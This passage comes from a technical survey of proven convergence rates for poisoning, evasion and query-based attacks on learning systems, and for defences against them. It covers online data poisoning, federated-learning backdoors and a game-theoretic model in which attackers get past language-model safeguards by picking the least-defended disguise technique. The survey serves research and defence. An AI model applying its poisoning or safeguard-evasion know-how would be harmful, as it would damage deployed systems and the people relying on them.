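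The theory also excludes projected gradient ascent, the standard way to keep a perturbation within its limit, because projection can cause jumps in the rate at which the attack's output changes with x. The adversarial training experiment used gradient ascent without projection.

The approach stops some cycling. In a two-parameter version of a generative adversarial network, where one model is trained to imitate data and another to detect the imitation, ordinary gradient descent ascent circles the solution. When the detecting model was restarted near zero and took ten ascent steps before each update of the imitating model, the imitating model converged to the correct answer.

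The guarantee does not cover attacks outside the set. Suppose f = 0.2xy − cos y, with y between −2π and 2π, and the only attack the learner considers is gradient ascent from y = −1. As the learner raises x from 0 to 1, the loss from this attack falls from 1 to 0.39, but the true worst-case loss rises from 1 to 1.65, which an attacker can reach by starting at y = 1 instead. Adding this second attack to the set fixes the problem, and the learner's best choice is then x = 0. But a network's inputs can have thousands of dimensions, and the learner can't know that a short list of attacks includes the worst one.

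Training against one attack can still help against others. On MNIST, Fiez and colleagues trained a network against ten steps of gradient ascent. It was more robust than a normally trained network to gradient ascent with other step sizes and numbers of steps, and to attacks using Adam, a variant of gradient ascent. Differentiating through the attack worked better than treating it as fixed. But these test attacks closely resemble the one used in training. Hamm and Mehra's model, which withstood the kind of attack used in its training, failed about half the time under a different kind. Guaranteeing robustness against every permitted attack would require a separate upper bound on the trained model's worst-case loss.

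## What rates are proved for attacks that run online?

An online attacker may alter a stream of data while the learner trains on it, or improve an attack by repeatedly querying a system. Researchers have proved rates for query attacks. When the follower's objective is strongly concave and the function values are noisy, the number of queries grows as d/ε⁴, where d is the number of variables. For attacks on streams, they have proved where the learner ends up and how well an attacker can pick its targets, but there is no comparable rate for an attacker who must act without knowing what data will come next.

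### Altering a data stream

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, study a learner that takes one gradient step on each example as it arrives. The attacker can alter up to k of the n examples. The learner clips every feature to the range from −1 to 1, so a single extreme example can't do unlimited damage. If f(w) is the damage when the learner uses model w, and w_t is the model after t examples, the attacker maximises one of two objectives:

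- In the semi-online setting, the objective is f(w_n), the damage done by the final model. This suits a model that goes into service only after training.
- In the fully online setting, it is f(w₁) + … + f(w_n). This suits a model that people use while it is still learning, such as a tool that predicts share prices.

The two objectives can favour altering different examples. Suppose the learner estimates a mean from 100 numbers by moving a tenth of the way towards each new one (w_new = 0.9w + 0.1z), and the attacker wants the estimate to be high. Raising the last number by 1 raises the final estimate by 0.1, while raising the first number by 1 raises it by only 0.000003, so a semi-online attacker should alter the last numbers. If the attacker instead cares about the sum of all the estimates, altering early numbers is better, because raising the first number by 1 adds almost 1 to the sum and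 raising the last adds only 0.1.

Wang and Chaudhuri assume that the attacker knows the whole stream and its order in advance. The attacker can then use the chain rule to compute how a change to one example affects every later model. With d features, computing the gradients for all n examples takes O(nd²) time. Classification error has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth substitute. An attacker that maximises the learner's logistic loss can get stuck at a model that gives every input the same label, so their attacker instead tries to make the model fit a validation set with all its labels reversed.

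Once the attacker has decided which examples to alter, choosing the alterations is an ordinary optimization problem with one player. If the objective is smooth, projected gradient ascent reaches a stationary attack in about 1/ε² steps, although the constant can depend on the length of the stream. Choosing which examples to alter is harder, because there are about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 out of 100. Wang and Chaudhuri use three heuristics for this choice. One repeatedly alters the example with the largest gradient, another alters a single consecutive block, and the third alters a block at the start and then examples at regular intervals.

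In their experiments, attackers who accounted for the order of the data did significantly more damage than attackers who ignored it. Learners whose step sizes shrank quickly were more vulnerable, perhaps because later clean examples then do less to undo an early attack.

### Acting without knowing the future

An attacker who intercepts live data has to alter each example before seeing the next. *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019) treats this as a problem in optimal control, the theory of steering a system that changes over time. The system's state is the learner's current model, which the attacker steers by changing the current example. Future examples are random, so the attacker needs a rule for altering whichever example arrives.

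The paper tests one attacker that plans using a model of the data and another that learns by trial and error. Both did nearly as much damage as a clairvoyant attacker. The paper also analyses how much an attacker loses by starting without knowing the data distribution. This loss is different from the number of steps needed to compute a good attack.

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, solve a simpler control problem exactly. Their attacker changes only the labels, moving each one towards the answer that a target model would give:

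new label = (1 − a) × true label + a × target label.

The labels are clean at a = 0, and the learner trains entirely on the attacker's target at a = 1. The attacker minimises the expected discounted sum, over time, of the squared size of its changes, weighted by C, plus the squared difference between the learner's predictions and the target's. The discount is so slight that the long run dominates the sum.

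For linear regression with very large batches, the long-run answer takes two lines to derive. If a stays constant, the learner's model settles a fraction a of the way from the true model to the target. In suitable units, the attacker's cost per step is then

½Ca² + ½(1 − a)²,

which is smallest at a = 1/(C + 1). When changes are cheap, C is close to 0 and the learner ends up near the target.

A small difference in C can have a large effect on accuracy. Suppose the learner classifies inputs by the sign of its prediction, and the target model reverses every sign. The learner's predictions are then 1 − 2a times the correct ones. As C drops below 1, a rises above 0.5 and every sign flips, so accuracy falls from 100% to 0. For example, a is 0.48 at C = 1.1 and 0.53 at C = 0.9. Margiotta and colleagues saw a similar drop in accuracy when they attacked a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten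 1s from 7s, and results with deeper networks were qualitatively consistent with the theory.

With small batches, they analyse a greedy attacker who looks only one training step ahead. For batches of m examples, with normally distributed inputs, the average model settles at a fraction

1/(1 + Cm/(m + 2))

of the way to the target. At C = 1 this is 0.5 for very large batches, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.75 for single examples. Small batches help the attacker because it can concentrate its changes on the examples that move the learner most. In simulations, a well-calibrated greedy attack did about as well as one computed with full knowledge of the future stream.

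These formulas describe the end state. In the large-batch case, one can also calculate how quickly the learner gets there under a constant attack. With the step size used in the simulations, each training step closes 2% of the remaining distance, so it takes about 34 steps to close half of it. This rate describes how fast the learner responds to a given attack and does not bound the computation needed to find that attack. For more complex models, finding it requires solving a difficult control problem.

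### Choosing which inputs to attack

A similar problem arises when the model is fixed and the attacker perturbs its inputs as they arrive. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) limits the attacker to perturbing at most k of n inputs, because every extra attempt increases the risk of detection. The inputs arrive in random order, and the attacker must decide whether to perturb each one before the next arrives. An input's value is the model's loss on it after a fixed attack method perturbs it.

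If the attacker can see these values, this is the k-secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each before seeing the next. The standard measure of success is the competitive ratio, which is c if, in a long stream, the expected total value of the algorithm's choices is at least c times the total for the k best inputs.

Mladenovic and colleagues propose an algorithm called Virtual+. It watches the first part of the stream without attacking and keeps a list of the k highest values. After that, it attacks any input whose value is at least as high as the lowest on the list, and updates the list each time, until it has made k attacks. For k = 2, if it watches a share α of the stream, they prove that its ratio is at least

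3α − α²(3 − 2 ln α).

This is largest when α is about 0.38, so the attacker should let 38% of the inputs pass, which gives a ratio of 0.427. If the two most valuable inputs have losses totaling 10, the attacker can expect a total loss of at least 4.27. For k = 3 and k = 4 the guarantees are 0.457 and 0.477, compared with 1/e, or about 0.368, for the best possible algorithm when k = 1. Other algorithms can achieve higher ratios, but they need many thresholds, which must be computed separately for each stream length.

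An attacker without access to the model has to estimate the values, for example from the losses of a similar model. Mladenovic and colleagues also prove bounds for this case, under further assumptions. In their experiments, a simple attack with one gradient step sometimes fooled the target model more often than a stronger attack with many. The ratio measures only how well the attacker chooses among inputs. They take the method for perturbing each input as given, so the theorem does not require the perturbations to be near stationary.

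### Estimating a gradient from queries

Estimating the gradient of a function h by changing one coordinate at a time takes d + 1 queries. A cheaper method picks a random direction u of length 1, moves a short distance τ along it, and computes

d × [h(x + τu) − h(x)]/τ × u.

The fraction is roughly the slope of h in the direction u. Multiplying this slope by u gives, on average, only 1/d of the gradient, so the estimate includes a factor of d. Two queries give an estimate that is almost right on average, but its squared error is about d times the squared length of the gradient. Averaging over q directions cuts the squared error by a factor of q.

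*Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses this estimator in projected gradient descent ascent. In its algorithm, ZO-Min-Max, the players take turns, so the follower estimates its gradient at the leader's new position.

One application is poisoning. The attacker chooses a shift a and adds it to the inputs of some of the training examples, and the learner fits a logistic regression w with a penalty of λ‖w‖². The attacker uses the zero-sum shortcut and maximises the learner's own training loss G(a, w). Reversing the sign gives

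min over a of max over w of −G(a, w).

The penalty makes −G strongly concave in w, as the theory requires, but the follower's problem can still be badly conditioned. Liu and colleagues used λ = 0.001, which guarantees a strong-concavity constant of only 0.002, so κ could be 500 if L is 1.

### The ZO-Min-Max theorem

Liu and colleagues measure stationarity by the projected-gradient mapping of both players together. They assume that f is smooth, that all its sampled gradients are bounded, that the follower's problem is strongly concave, and that both players choose from bounded convex sets. If the algorithm picks one of its iterates at random, the expected square of the residual there is at most of order

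1/T + 1/b + d/q,

provided that τ is small enough. The symbols are:

- T is the number of iterations.
- b is the number of random training examples used in each gradient estimate.
- q is the number of random directions used in each estimate.
- d is the number of variables, which the theorem takes to be the same for both players.

Only the first term shrinks as the algorithm runs. If b and q stay fixed, the residual falls at first and then levels off at a value set by the noise in the gradient estimates.

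For the residual to reach ε, each term in the bound on its square must be of order ε², so T and b have to be about 1/ε² and q about d/ε². The algorithm evaluates every direction on every example, which takes about bq = d/ε⁴ function values per iteration, or about d/ε⁶ over all T iterations.

With d = 100 and all other constants set to 1, that is 10⁸ queries for ε = 0.1 and 10¹⁴ for ε = 0.01. At a thousand queries per second, the first takes 28 hours and the second over 3,000 years.

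The theorem also assumes that, to estimate a gradient in w, the attacker can obtain the value of the training loss at parameters it chooses, on data that include the learner's clean examples. Few poisoning attackers would have this access, and sending inputs to a deployed model doesn't provide it. Liu and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker doesn't need to know the formula for the loss or the clean data, but it still needs a source of loss values.

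### What happened in the tests

In the poisoning test, the attacker could shift 15% of the training examples. Liu and colleagues ran 50,000 iterations with b = 100 and q = 5 and averaged the results over 10 random trials. The clean model classified 94% of test examples correctly, and the poisoned one fewer than 70%. A version of the attack with access to exact gradients did about the same damage.

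The residual levelled off above the one reached with exact gradients, as the theorem predicts for fixed b and q, but well below the theorem's bound. With q = 5 and constants of 1, the term d/q is above 1 for any problem with more than five variables, so the theorem guarantees very little at these settings.

The zero-sum objective worked here, although it barely affected logistic regression in the MNIST experiments of Lu, Kamath and Yu. The results don't conflict, because their attacker added new examples equal to 3% of the training set, while the attacker here altered 15% of the existing examples.

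A second test used the same algorithm for evasion. The attacker looked for a single perturbation that would fool two image classifiers on two classes of 20 images each. The follower was a choice of weights on the four combinations of classifier and class, rather than a learner. It put more weight on the combinations where the attack was weakest, and a penalty made its problem strongly concave. The attacker knew these weights, so it needed queries only to estimate the gradient with respect to the perturbation. The resulting attack was slightly weaker than one computed from exact gradients, and the residual again levelled off.

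### Better query-only methods

Much of the 1/ε⁶ in ZO-Min-Max's rate comes from evaluating every random direction on every example. *Zeroth-Order Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Problems with Improved Complexities* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) instead pairs each direction with its own random example. An accurate enough estimate then takes about d/ε² pairs, compared with d/ε⁴ combinations in ZO-Min-Max. This reduces the total number of evaluations over the run to order d/ε⁴.

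They also reduce the effect of κ by letting the follower take many steps for each leader step. With exact function values, the bound is κ⁵d/ε² for one follower step per leader step, and κ²d/ε², up to a logarithmic factor, for about κ log(1/ε) follower steps. Their bounds apply to the gradient of the value function Φ.

*Gradient Free Minimax Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that reuses examples to reduce noise. It occasionally estimates the gradient accurately, one coordinate at a time, then updates that estimate with fewer queries by using random directions. Under averaged smoothness, it needs about κ³d/ε³ queries, which is fewer than κ²d/ε⁴ when κ is below 1/ε.

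When the follower's objective is concave but not strongly concave, *Derivative-free Alternating Projection Algorithms for General Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2021) gives a method that takes about 1/ε⁴ iterations with exact function values. Each iteration uses on the order of d queries. The paper also tests the method on poisoning a logistic regression.

The table sets κ to 10, ε to 0.01, d to 1,000 and all other constants to 1, and omits logarithms.

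| Follower and function values | Queries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave, noisy, ZO-Min-Max | d/ε⁶, without the factor for κ | 10¹⁵ |
| Strongly concave, noisy | κ²d/ε⁴ | 10¹³ |
| Strongly concave, noisy with averaged smoothness | κ³d/ε³ | 10¹² |
| Strongly concave, exact | κ²d/ε² | 10⁹ |
| Merely concave, exact | d/ε⁴ | 10¹¹ |

In *Zeroth-Order primal-dual Alternating Projection Gradient Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Problems*, Zhang, Xu and Dai (2024) reduce the number of iterations from 1/ε⁸ to 1/ε^6.5, up to logarithmic factors, when the follower's objective is concave but not strongly concave and function values are noisy. Their method also handles linear constraints that link the two players' choices, which arise in attacks on networks with limited capacity.

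This may seem to conflict with the PPAD-hardness of games with linked constraints. But in those games, the constraint also restricts how the leader may move while the follower stays fixed. Here only the follower has to satisfy it, after seeing the leader's choice. If the constraint is Ax + By ≤ c, Zhang and colleagues replace it with a price v ≥ 0 for breaking it and solve

min over x and v of max over y of f(x, y) − v·(Ax + By − c).

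The leader now chooses x and v together, the follower chooses y, and neither restricts the other.

The bounds are larger still for objectives with kinks. One that Shi and Luo prove grows as d³/(δ⁴ε³). Their definition of stationarity may use slopes from anywhere within a distance δ of the point.

### How many queries are unavoidable?

Each query-only bound for smooth objectives contains a factor of d. Xia and Yuan (2026) prove in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* that an attacker can't, in general, remove this factor by learning the useful directions once and reusing them. Even with a single player, reaching a gradient of norm ε takes on the order of d/ε⁴ noisy function values or d/ε² exact ones in the worst case. The bounds cover randomised algorithms that can query any point and, with noisy values, reuse any sample.

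Their hard functions build on the chain of Carmon and colleagues, with about 1/ε² links that each depend on a new hidden direction. Finding one direction takes about d exact queries or d/ε² noisy ones, and the method has to find a new direction at every link.

Like the one-player bound for gradients, these lower bounds apply to minimax problems. The methods of Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore have the best possible powers of d and 1/ε, up to logarithms, and only the dependence on κ could improve. The 1/ε³ rate of Xu and colleagues is consistent with the lower bound because it assumes averaged smoothness, which excludes the hard functions used to prove the bound.

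The noisy bound holds only when d is large compared with 1/ε². If the constants are 1, d must be at least about 900 for ε = 0.1 and about 180,000 for ε = 0.01. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 variables, which is enough for ε = 0.1 but not for ε = 0.01.

### Learning from one number at a time

The query methods above compare function values at two nearby points on the same random example. An attacker on a live system may get only one number for each attempt, which is called bandit feedback.

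*On Poisoned Wardrop Equilibrium in Congestion Games* (Pan and Zhu, 2022) studies an attacker who falsifies the data behind a route-planning service. The attacker, as leader, chooses how to distort reported traffic and demand. The drivers then settle into an equilibrium in which, according to the false data, no driver could save time by switching routes. The attacker wants a high ratio of total travel time to the lowest total possible without an attack, but its objective includes a penalty for large distortions.

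After each attempt, the attacker observes only the total travel time. From this it can compute its loss F at a randomly shifted attack x + u, where u has length r, and estimate the gradient as

(d/r²) × F(x + u) × u.

On average, this estimate equals the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of F, but a single estimate is extremely noisy. Its length is d|F|/r, however small the true gradient is. In Pan and Zhu's simulated road network, the attack on reported traffic alone has 5,776 variables, so with F = 1 and r = 0.1, every estimate would have a length of 57,760.

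Pan and Zhu prove that averaging a number of samples polynomial in d and 1/ε gives, with high probability, an estimate within ε of the true gradient. They don't bound the number of gradient steps, so this is not a rate for the whole attack. They also show that, under certain conditions, the attacker's gradient changes smoothly near a given attack. If one smoothness constant held everywhere, about 1/ε² steps would probably be enough, by the one-player argument, and the total number of samples would be polynomial too. But traffic must settle into a new equilibrium for each sample, so even a modest polynomial number of samples could be impractical.

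Pan and Zhu tested the method on a simulated month-long evacuation of 34,200 people a day through the road network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota. After 15 simulated days, total travel time was more than four times the optimum, and from day 20 it stayed at about 3.6 times. They interpret this levelling off as convergence to a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. That doesn't follow, because the simulation repeatedly multiplied the step size by 0.95, so the attack would eventually have stopped changing even far from an equilibrium.

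## What rates are proved for defences that run online?

An online defence adjusts a model, or the rules for accepting data, round by round as attacks arrive. If the losses are convex, the defender's average regret can fall as 1/√T over T rounds, so it drops below ε after about 1/ε² rounds. Guarantees for neural networks are weaker. One defence for federated learning provably reaches a first-order equilibrium with about 1/ε⁶ samples, but the proof relies on strong assumptions and covers only simulated play before deployment.

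### Regret and stationarity

If w_t is the learner's model in round t and f_t is that round's loss, the average regret over T rounds is

(1/T) × [f₁(w₁) + … + f_T(w_T) − min over w of (f₁(w) + … + f_T(w))].

A stationarity bound limits how much a player could gain by moving slightly away from one point, while a regret bound limits how much better the player could have done over a whole run with any fixed choice, near or far. Neither bound implies the other. In the earlier example with the value function 1 − x², a leader who stays at x = 0 has a zero gradient but an average regret of 1, because the value at x = 1 is 0. With the value function |x|, a leader who stays at x = 0.01 has an average regret of 0.01, although the slope there is 1.

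A learner with low regret can still have a high loss. In the (w − a)² game, an attacker who plays −1 and 1 equally often gives every fixed model an average loss of at least 1 per round, so a learner with no regret may have that loss too.

Low regret is more informative when the attacker best-responds, meaning that it always picks the worst attack on the current model. Suppose also that the game is zero-sum and neither player's choice limits the other's options. The learner then loses Φ(w_t) in round t, where Φ(w) is the loss of model w against its worst attack. Any fixed model w would have lost at most Φ(w) per round against the same attacks. So if the average regret is at most ε, the average of Φ(w_t) is within ε of the lowest possible worst-case loss, and so is the worst-case loss of at least one of the models. If Φ is convex, the same holds for the model obtained by averaging all the w_t.

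This guarantee is global, unlike a guarantee of a small gradient. Low regret is hard to achieve without convexity. If the loss is the same in every round, a learner with low regret has found an approximate global minimum, and finding one is intractable in general.

Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald (2022), in *Robust No-Regret Learning in Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, extend the argument to convex-concave games in which the leader's choice restricts the follower's. In these games, a leader with no ordinary regret can still have a higher loss than necessary. In their example, the leader minimises x² + y + 1 and the follower maximises it subject to x + y ≤ 1. At x = 0 and y = 1, neither player has any regret, because x = 0 is the leader's best reply to y = 1, and y = 1 is the highest value the follower can choose when x = 0. The leader's loss is 2, but if the leader chose x = ½, the follower could go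 no higher than y = ½, and the loss would be 1.75.

The leader's regret can be defined as the difference between its actual losses and the losses it would have had from one fixed choice, with the follower responding to that choice. If the average regret is at most ε, the loss from the leader's average choice is within ε of its Stackelberg value. Online gradient descent achieves this in about 1/ε² rounds when the follower's best responses are exact. If the follower also has to find its response by gradient descent, the method takes about 1/ε³ gradient steps in total.

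### A certified bound on poisoning damage

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) uses regret to bound the damage from any poisoning attack on a given defence. The learner has n clean examples, and the attacker moves first by adding βn poisoned ones. The learner then discards every point outside a permitted set, such as points too far from the centre of their class, and trains on the rest with a convex loss.

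They bound the model's loss on clean data by its loss on clean and poisoned data together. This is valid because losses are never negative. The quantity to compute is then

M = max over permitted poison of min over w of the total training loss, divided by n.

This is the zero-sum shortcut again, used here to give the learner an upper bound on the damage. The bound is loose when the model doesn't fit the poison, as in the averaging example.

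Computing M directly means searching over whole poisoned data sets. Steinhardt and colleagues swap the min and the max, which can only raise the value. Once w is fixed, the worst attack simply repeats the single most damaging permitted point, so the problem becomes minimising

U(w) = average clean loss + β × (largest loss at any permitted point).

U is convex in w whatever the shape of the permitted set, and its value at any w is an upper bound on M. The algorithm runs for T = βn rounds, each with three steps:

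1. Find the permitted point with the largest loss under the current model, and add it to the attack.
2. Compute U for the current model, and keep the lowest value so far as the certified bound.
3. Take a gradient step that lowers the clean loss plus β times the loss at the new point.

The learner's loss in each round of this calculation is U(w_t). The best fixed model in hindsight is the one that minimises the clean loss plus the loss on all the points found, which is exactly the model that the learner would train on the poisoned data set. The average of U(w_t) therefore exceeds the training loss under the attack by the average regret. The certified bound is no higher than that average, so

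certified bound − training loss under the attack ≤ average regret.

M lies between the two quantities on the left. As the regret approaches zero, the bound becomes tight and the attack becomes nearly optimal for the total loss. Steinhardt and colleagues show that the average regret falls at least as fast as 1/√T, and sometimes as fast as log(T)/T. With β = 0.3 and 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s, T is about 3,900, so 1/√T is about 0.016.

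The experiments used linear support vector machines and, at first, an idealised filter that knew the true centre of each class. With 30% poison, no attack tested raised the error above 4% on the handwritten digits or on photographs of dogs and fish, where the certified limits were 7% and 10% respectively. Film reviews were much more vulnerable, and adding 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant, which makes it easier for an attacker to get poison past the filter.

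In practice, a filter has to estimate the class centres from data that may be poisoned. An attacker can shift these estimates so that the filter accepts points it would otherwise reject. With 30% poison, this attack raised the error to 40% on the digits and 22% on the photographs. The regret argument no longer guarantees that the gap closes for such a filter, because a mixture of two attacks that pass the filter may not pass it.

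The learner needs to know the attacker's budget but not its method. It also needs clean data to compute the certificate, so the certificate is a tool for testing a defence before deployment. The certificate assumes that clean training loss is close to test loss and that the filter removes little important clean data. It fails for non-convex losses, because an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum.

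### Training against flipped labels

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) proposes FLORAL, a defence against attackers who change only the labels of training examples. The model is a kernel support vector machine, which classifies an input by its similarity to the training examples. Each example has a weight between 0 and a fixed cap, and examples with large weights have the most influence on the boundary between the classes.

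The learner leads by choosing the weights, and a simulated attacker follows by flipping the labels of the k examples with the largest weights. The game is general-sum. An attacker who maximised the training loss would flip labels far from the boundary, where a learner can easily recognise them as outliers.

In each round, the attacker finds the B examples with the largest weights and flips the labels of k of them, chosen at random. The learner takes one gradient step on its training objective with the flipped labels, then projects the weights onto the permitted set, where each weight is within its limits and the two classes have equal total weight.

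Two lemmas bound how far the weights are from an equilibrium. Together they give an inequality of the form

new distance ≤ ρ × old distance + constant × (difference between current and equilibrium labels).

When play is close enough to an equilibrium, the attacker flips the same labels as at the equilibrium, so the last term is zero. If ρ is below 1, the distance then shrinks by that factor each round, and the number of rounds grows only as log(1/ε). With ρ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the distance by a factor of 100. The theorem itself states only that play starting close enough stays close and converges. Another result guarantees convergence from any starting point if changing the labels moves the weights little compared with the gap between the kth and (k+1)th largest weights.

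The proof has a gap. It measures distance by the largest difference in any single weight, and with that measure, a small enough step size makes ρ less than 1 only if each example's similarity to itself exceeds its total similarity to all the others. For three examples with a similarity of 0.6 to each other and 1 to themselves, ρ is 1 + 0.2η for small step sizes η, which is always above 1. Using Euclidean distance instead repairs the local result when the matrix of similarities is positive definite, because the learner is then doing projected gradient descent on a strongly convex function. The rate depends on that matrix's condition number and can be slow.

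The theorem also assumes that the attacker always flips the same labels at the equilibrium. The algorithm flips a random selection, so the flipped labels can keep changing even at the equilibrium. Such an equilibrium is also only locally best for the learner, since weights far from it might lead to a less damaging set of flips.

On a synthetic data set with 25% of the labels flipped, FLORAL reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary support vector machine and 64.7% for a neural network. On film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, it reached 86.4% using features from the language model RoBERTa, while RoBERTa with its usual classifier reached 77.2%. However, an ordinary support vector machine on the same features reached 85.8%, so most of that improvement does not come from the game.

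Running FLORAL doesn't require knowing which labels a real attacker has flipped, and Bal and colleagues found that it also helped against other label attacks. But the convergence theorem concerns the simulated attacker's rule and doesn't bound the damage from labels that a real attacker flipped before training.

### Preparing for several types of attack

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send their updates to a server, which combines them. A malicious device can send a harmful update, and the server may not know what kind of attack it faces. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the server the leader. The server commits to a policy that sets, in each round, how strictly to filter the updates and how to clean the resulting model. Each type of attacker then chooses its best response to that policy.

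The server learns this policy in two stages. In simulated pre-training, it plays against attackers drawn from a list of types and looks for a policy that performs well after a small adjustment. During real training, it makes that adjustment with gradient steps based on the updates it receives. This approach, a form of meta-learning, lets the server respond to evidence about which attacker it faces.

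The convergence theorem covers the first stage. Its target is a point where neither the server nor any type of attacker can improve its objective by more than ε, to first order, by moving a distance of at most 1. The algorithm needs about 1/ε² server steps, with about log(1/ε) attacker steps per server step. Each gradient estimate uses about 1/ε⁴ samples, where a sample is a simulated run of federated training. The total is about 1/ε⁶ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With all other constants set to 1, that is a million samples at ε = 0.1 and 10¹² at ε = 0.01.

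The exponent is probably not the best possible, since the method of Yang, Orvieto and colleagues needs only about 1/ε⁴ noisy gradients in a minimax game under a similar condition on the follower. The proof by Li and colleagues relies on three main assumptions:

- The game is strictly competitive, which means that the server's reward falls in fixed proportion as the attacker's rises. This makes the game equivalent to a zero-sum one, so the server can use a result like Danskin's theorem and avoid inverting a Hessian.
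- The attacker's problem satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, so an attacker following gradients can't get stuck at a weak attack. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this has no theoretical justification here and cite experimental evidence for it.
- The objectives have smooth gradients, and the gradient estimates have bounded variance.

The first assumption suits attacks that try to ruin the model, but it doesn't suit backdoors, because the server's reward in the formal game is the model's performance on ordinary data, which a backdoor can leave intact. In one test on CIFAR-10 with simple averaging of updates, a backdoor attack succeeded 100% of the time while accuracy on ordinary data stayed at 71%, about the same as without an attack.

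There is also a bound on how much worse the policy can do against a type of attack missing from the list. It depends on how much the new attack changes the distribution of whole training runs. Small differences in each round can add up over hundreds of rounds, so the bound may be too loose to be useful even for a fairly similar attack.

The experiments used 100 devices, with 5 to 20 of them malicious for each type of attack. Against one combination of model poisoning and a backdoor, accuracy with the defence averaged 69.5% and the backdoor worked 0.25% of the time. With simple averaging, the figures were 31.0% and 82.2%. A combination of two existing defences came close to the new one, with 68.2% and 2.7%. In this test, the server had pre-trained against the same attacks, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to it.

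Another test did use attackers that best-responded in pre-training. The resulting policy adapted to an unfamiliar poisoning attack almost as well as a policy trained against that attack. It did worse against a backdoor whose trigger the server did not know, and the backdoor still worked nearly half the time at the end of training. The tested algorithms also omit second derivatives that the theorem's version requires, so the 1/ε⁶ rate does not apply to them.

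### Trimming a stream of data

A simpler online defence is to discard extreme values as they arrive. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which a data collector announces a cutoff and an attacker injects false values just inside it. The collector leads, and both can change their positions each round.

One of their strategies is a version of tit-for-tat. The collector trims lightly while the data look acceptable, and trims heavily forever once they look too bad. Suppose the attacker gains g per round by cheating and g − δ by complying, values the next round at a fraction d of the current one, and escapes detection with probability p each time it cheats. Complying forever is worth (g − δ)/(1 − d), and cheating until caught is worth g/(1 − dp). The attacker therefore complies if

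δ < g × (d − dp)/(1 − dp).

With d = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the attacker will give up to 82% of its gain to keep the collector lenient. With p = 0.9, it will give up at most 47%, and with p = 1, when cheating always escapes detection, it has no reason to comply. This result bounds the attacker's incentives but doesn't give a rate of convergence. It assumes the attacker knows the collector's rule and cares about the future.

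The second strategy, called Elastic, tightens the cutoff in proportion to the attacker's last move instead of punishing it forever. Fu and colleagues prove that the players' utilities then oscillate indefinitely, like two masses joined by a spring. The proof assumes that the game obeys the principle of least action from physics, an assumption they don't derive from the players' incentives. In their experiments, however, each player adjusts its position by k times the other's last deviation, and a short calculation shows that the distance from the resting point then shrinks by a factor of k² every two rounds. With k = 0.5, 0.4% of the distance remains after eight rounds. This rate applies only if the attacker follows the prescribed rule.

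The new strategies had small benefits in a classification test with an attack ratio of 0.4. Accuracy was 96.8% on clean data, 95.5% with no defence, and between 95.6% and 96.1% with the new strategies. Fixed cutoffs did slightly worse than no defence.

### Defending a reinforcement learner

A reinforcement learner chooses actions to try to maximise its total reward over time. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can alter the environment's state or the learner's observations, actions or rewards, within limits that keep the attack stealthy. The learner first commits to a policy, and the attacker then chooses the best attack against it.

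Once the learner's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the learner as part of the environment, so finding the best attack is an ordinary planning problem in a slightly larger environment. Standard algorithms solve it in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the policy. An attacker who knows neither can learn the attack from a polynomial number of interactions.

Finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard if the attacker can falsify observations. Suppose two states are equally likely, the learner must turn left in one and right in the other, and a correct turn earns 1. If the attacker can swap the observations, a learner that trusts them earns 0. The best it can do is ignore them and earn ½ on average. In larger environments, the learner has to find actions that work across many states it can't tell apart.

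McMahan and colleagues show that, when there are no observation attacks, an optimal defence that depends only on the current state can often be computed in polynomial time. This result bounds computation time rather than the number of steps to a stationary point. If the attacker aims to minimise the learner's reward, the defence secures at least the value of the game against every permitted attack. The learner needs to know what the attacker can change but not which attack it will use.

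### Dividing a limited budget

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, model attempts to get past a language model's safeguards. The defender leads by dividing a budget c among pairs of a harmful goal and a technique for disguising it. The attacker then uses the least defended technique for each goal. If there are S techniques, with S at least c, and work on one technique doesn't help against the others, the attacker's success rate at equilibrium is

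1 − (c/S) × (probability of the most common goal).

The defender allocates everything to the most common goal and divides it evenly among the techniques, since the attacker would choose whichever one was least defended. If c = 10, S = 30 and the most common goal accounts for a quarter of attempts, the attacker succeeds about 92% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also simulate a defender that finds this allocation online. In each round, the defender increases its effort on the currently weakest techniques and projects the result back onto the budget. This is a projected subgradient method. It uses subgradients because the defender's objective has a kink wherever two techniques are equally weak. In simulations with 6 goals and 30 techniques, the attacker's success rate approached the predicted value over 12,000 rounds.

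They don't prove a rate, but one follows from the regret argument. The defender's objective is concave, its subgradients have length at most 1, and any two allocations are at most √2c apart. With suitable step sizes, the average allocation achieves an objective value within ε of the best after about c²/ε² rounds, or a million rounds for c = 10 and ε = 0.01. This rate assumes the defender knows how common each goal is and can measure its protection against every technique. It does not cover techniques missing from the defender's list.

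## Do the theorems describe neural networks and language models?

The theorems only partly describe neural networks and language models. The main convergence theorem for adversarial training assumes that finding the worst perturbation is a strongly concave problem, and standard ReLU networks violate this assumption. For language models, researchers have proved that a defender at equilibrium gives safe answers, but not that training reaches an equilibrium. The only convergence rate they have proved applies to games small enough to write out as a table of probabilities.

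### A convergence theorem for adversarial training

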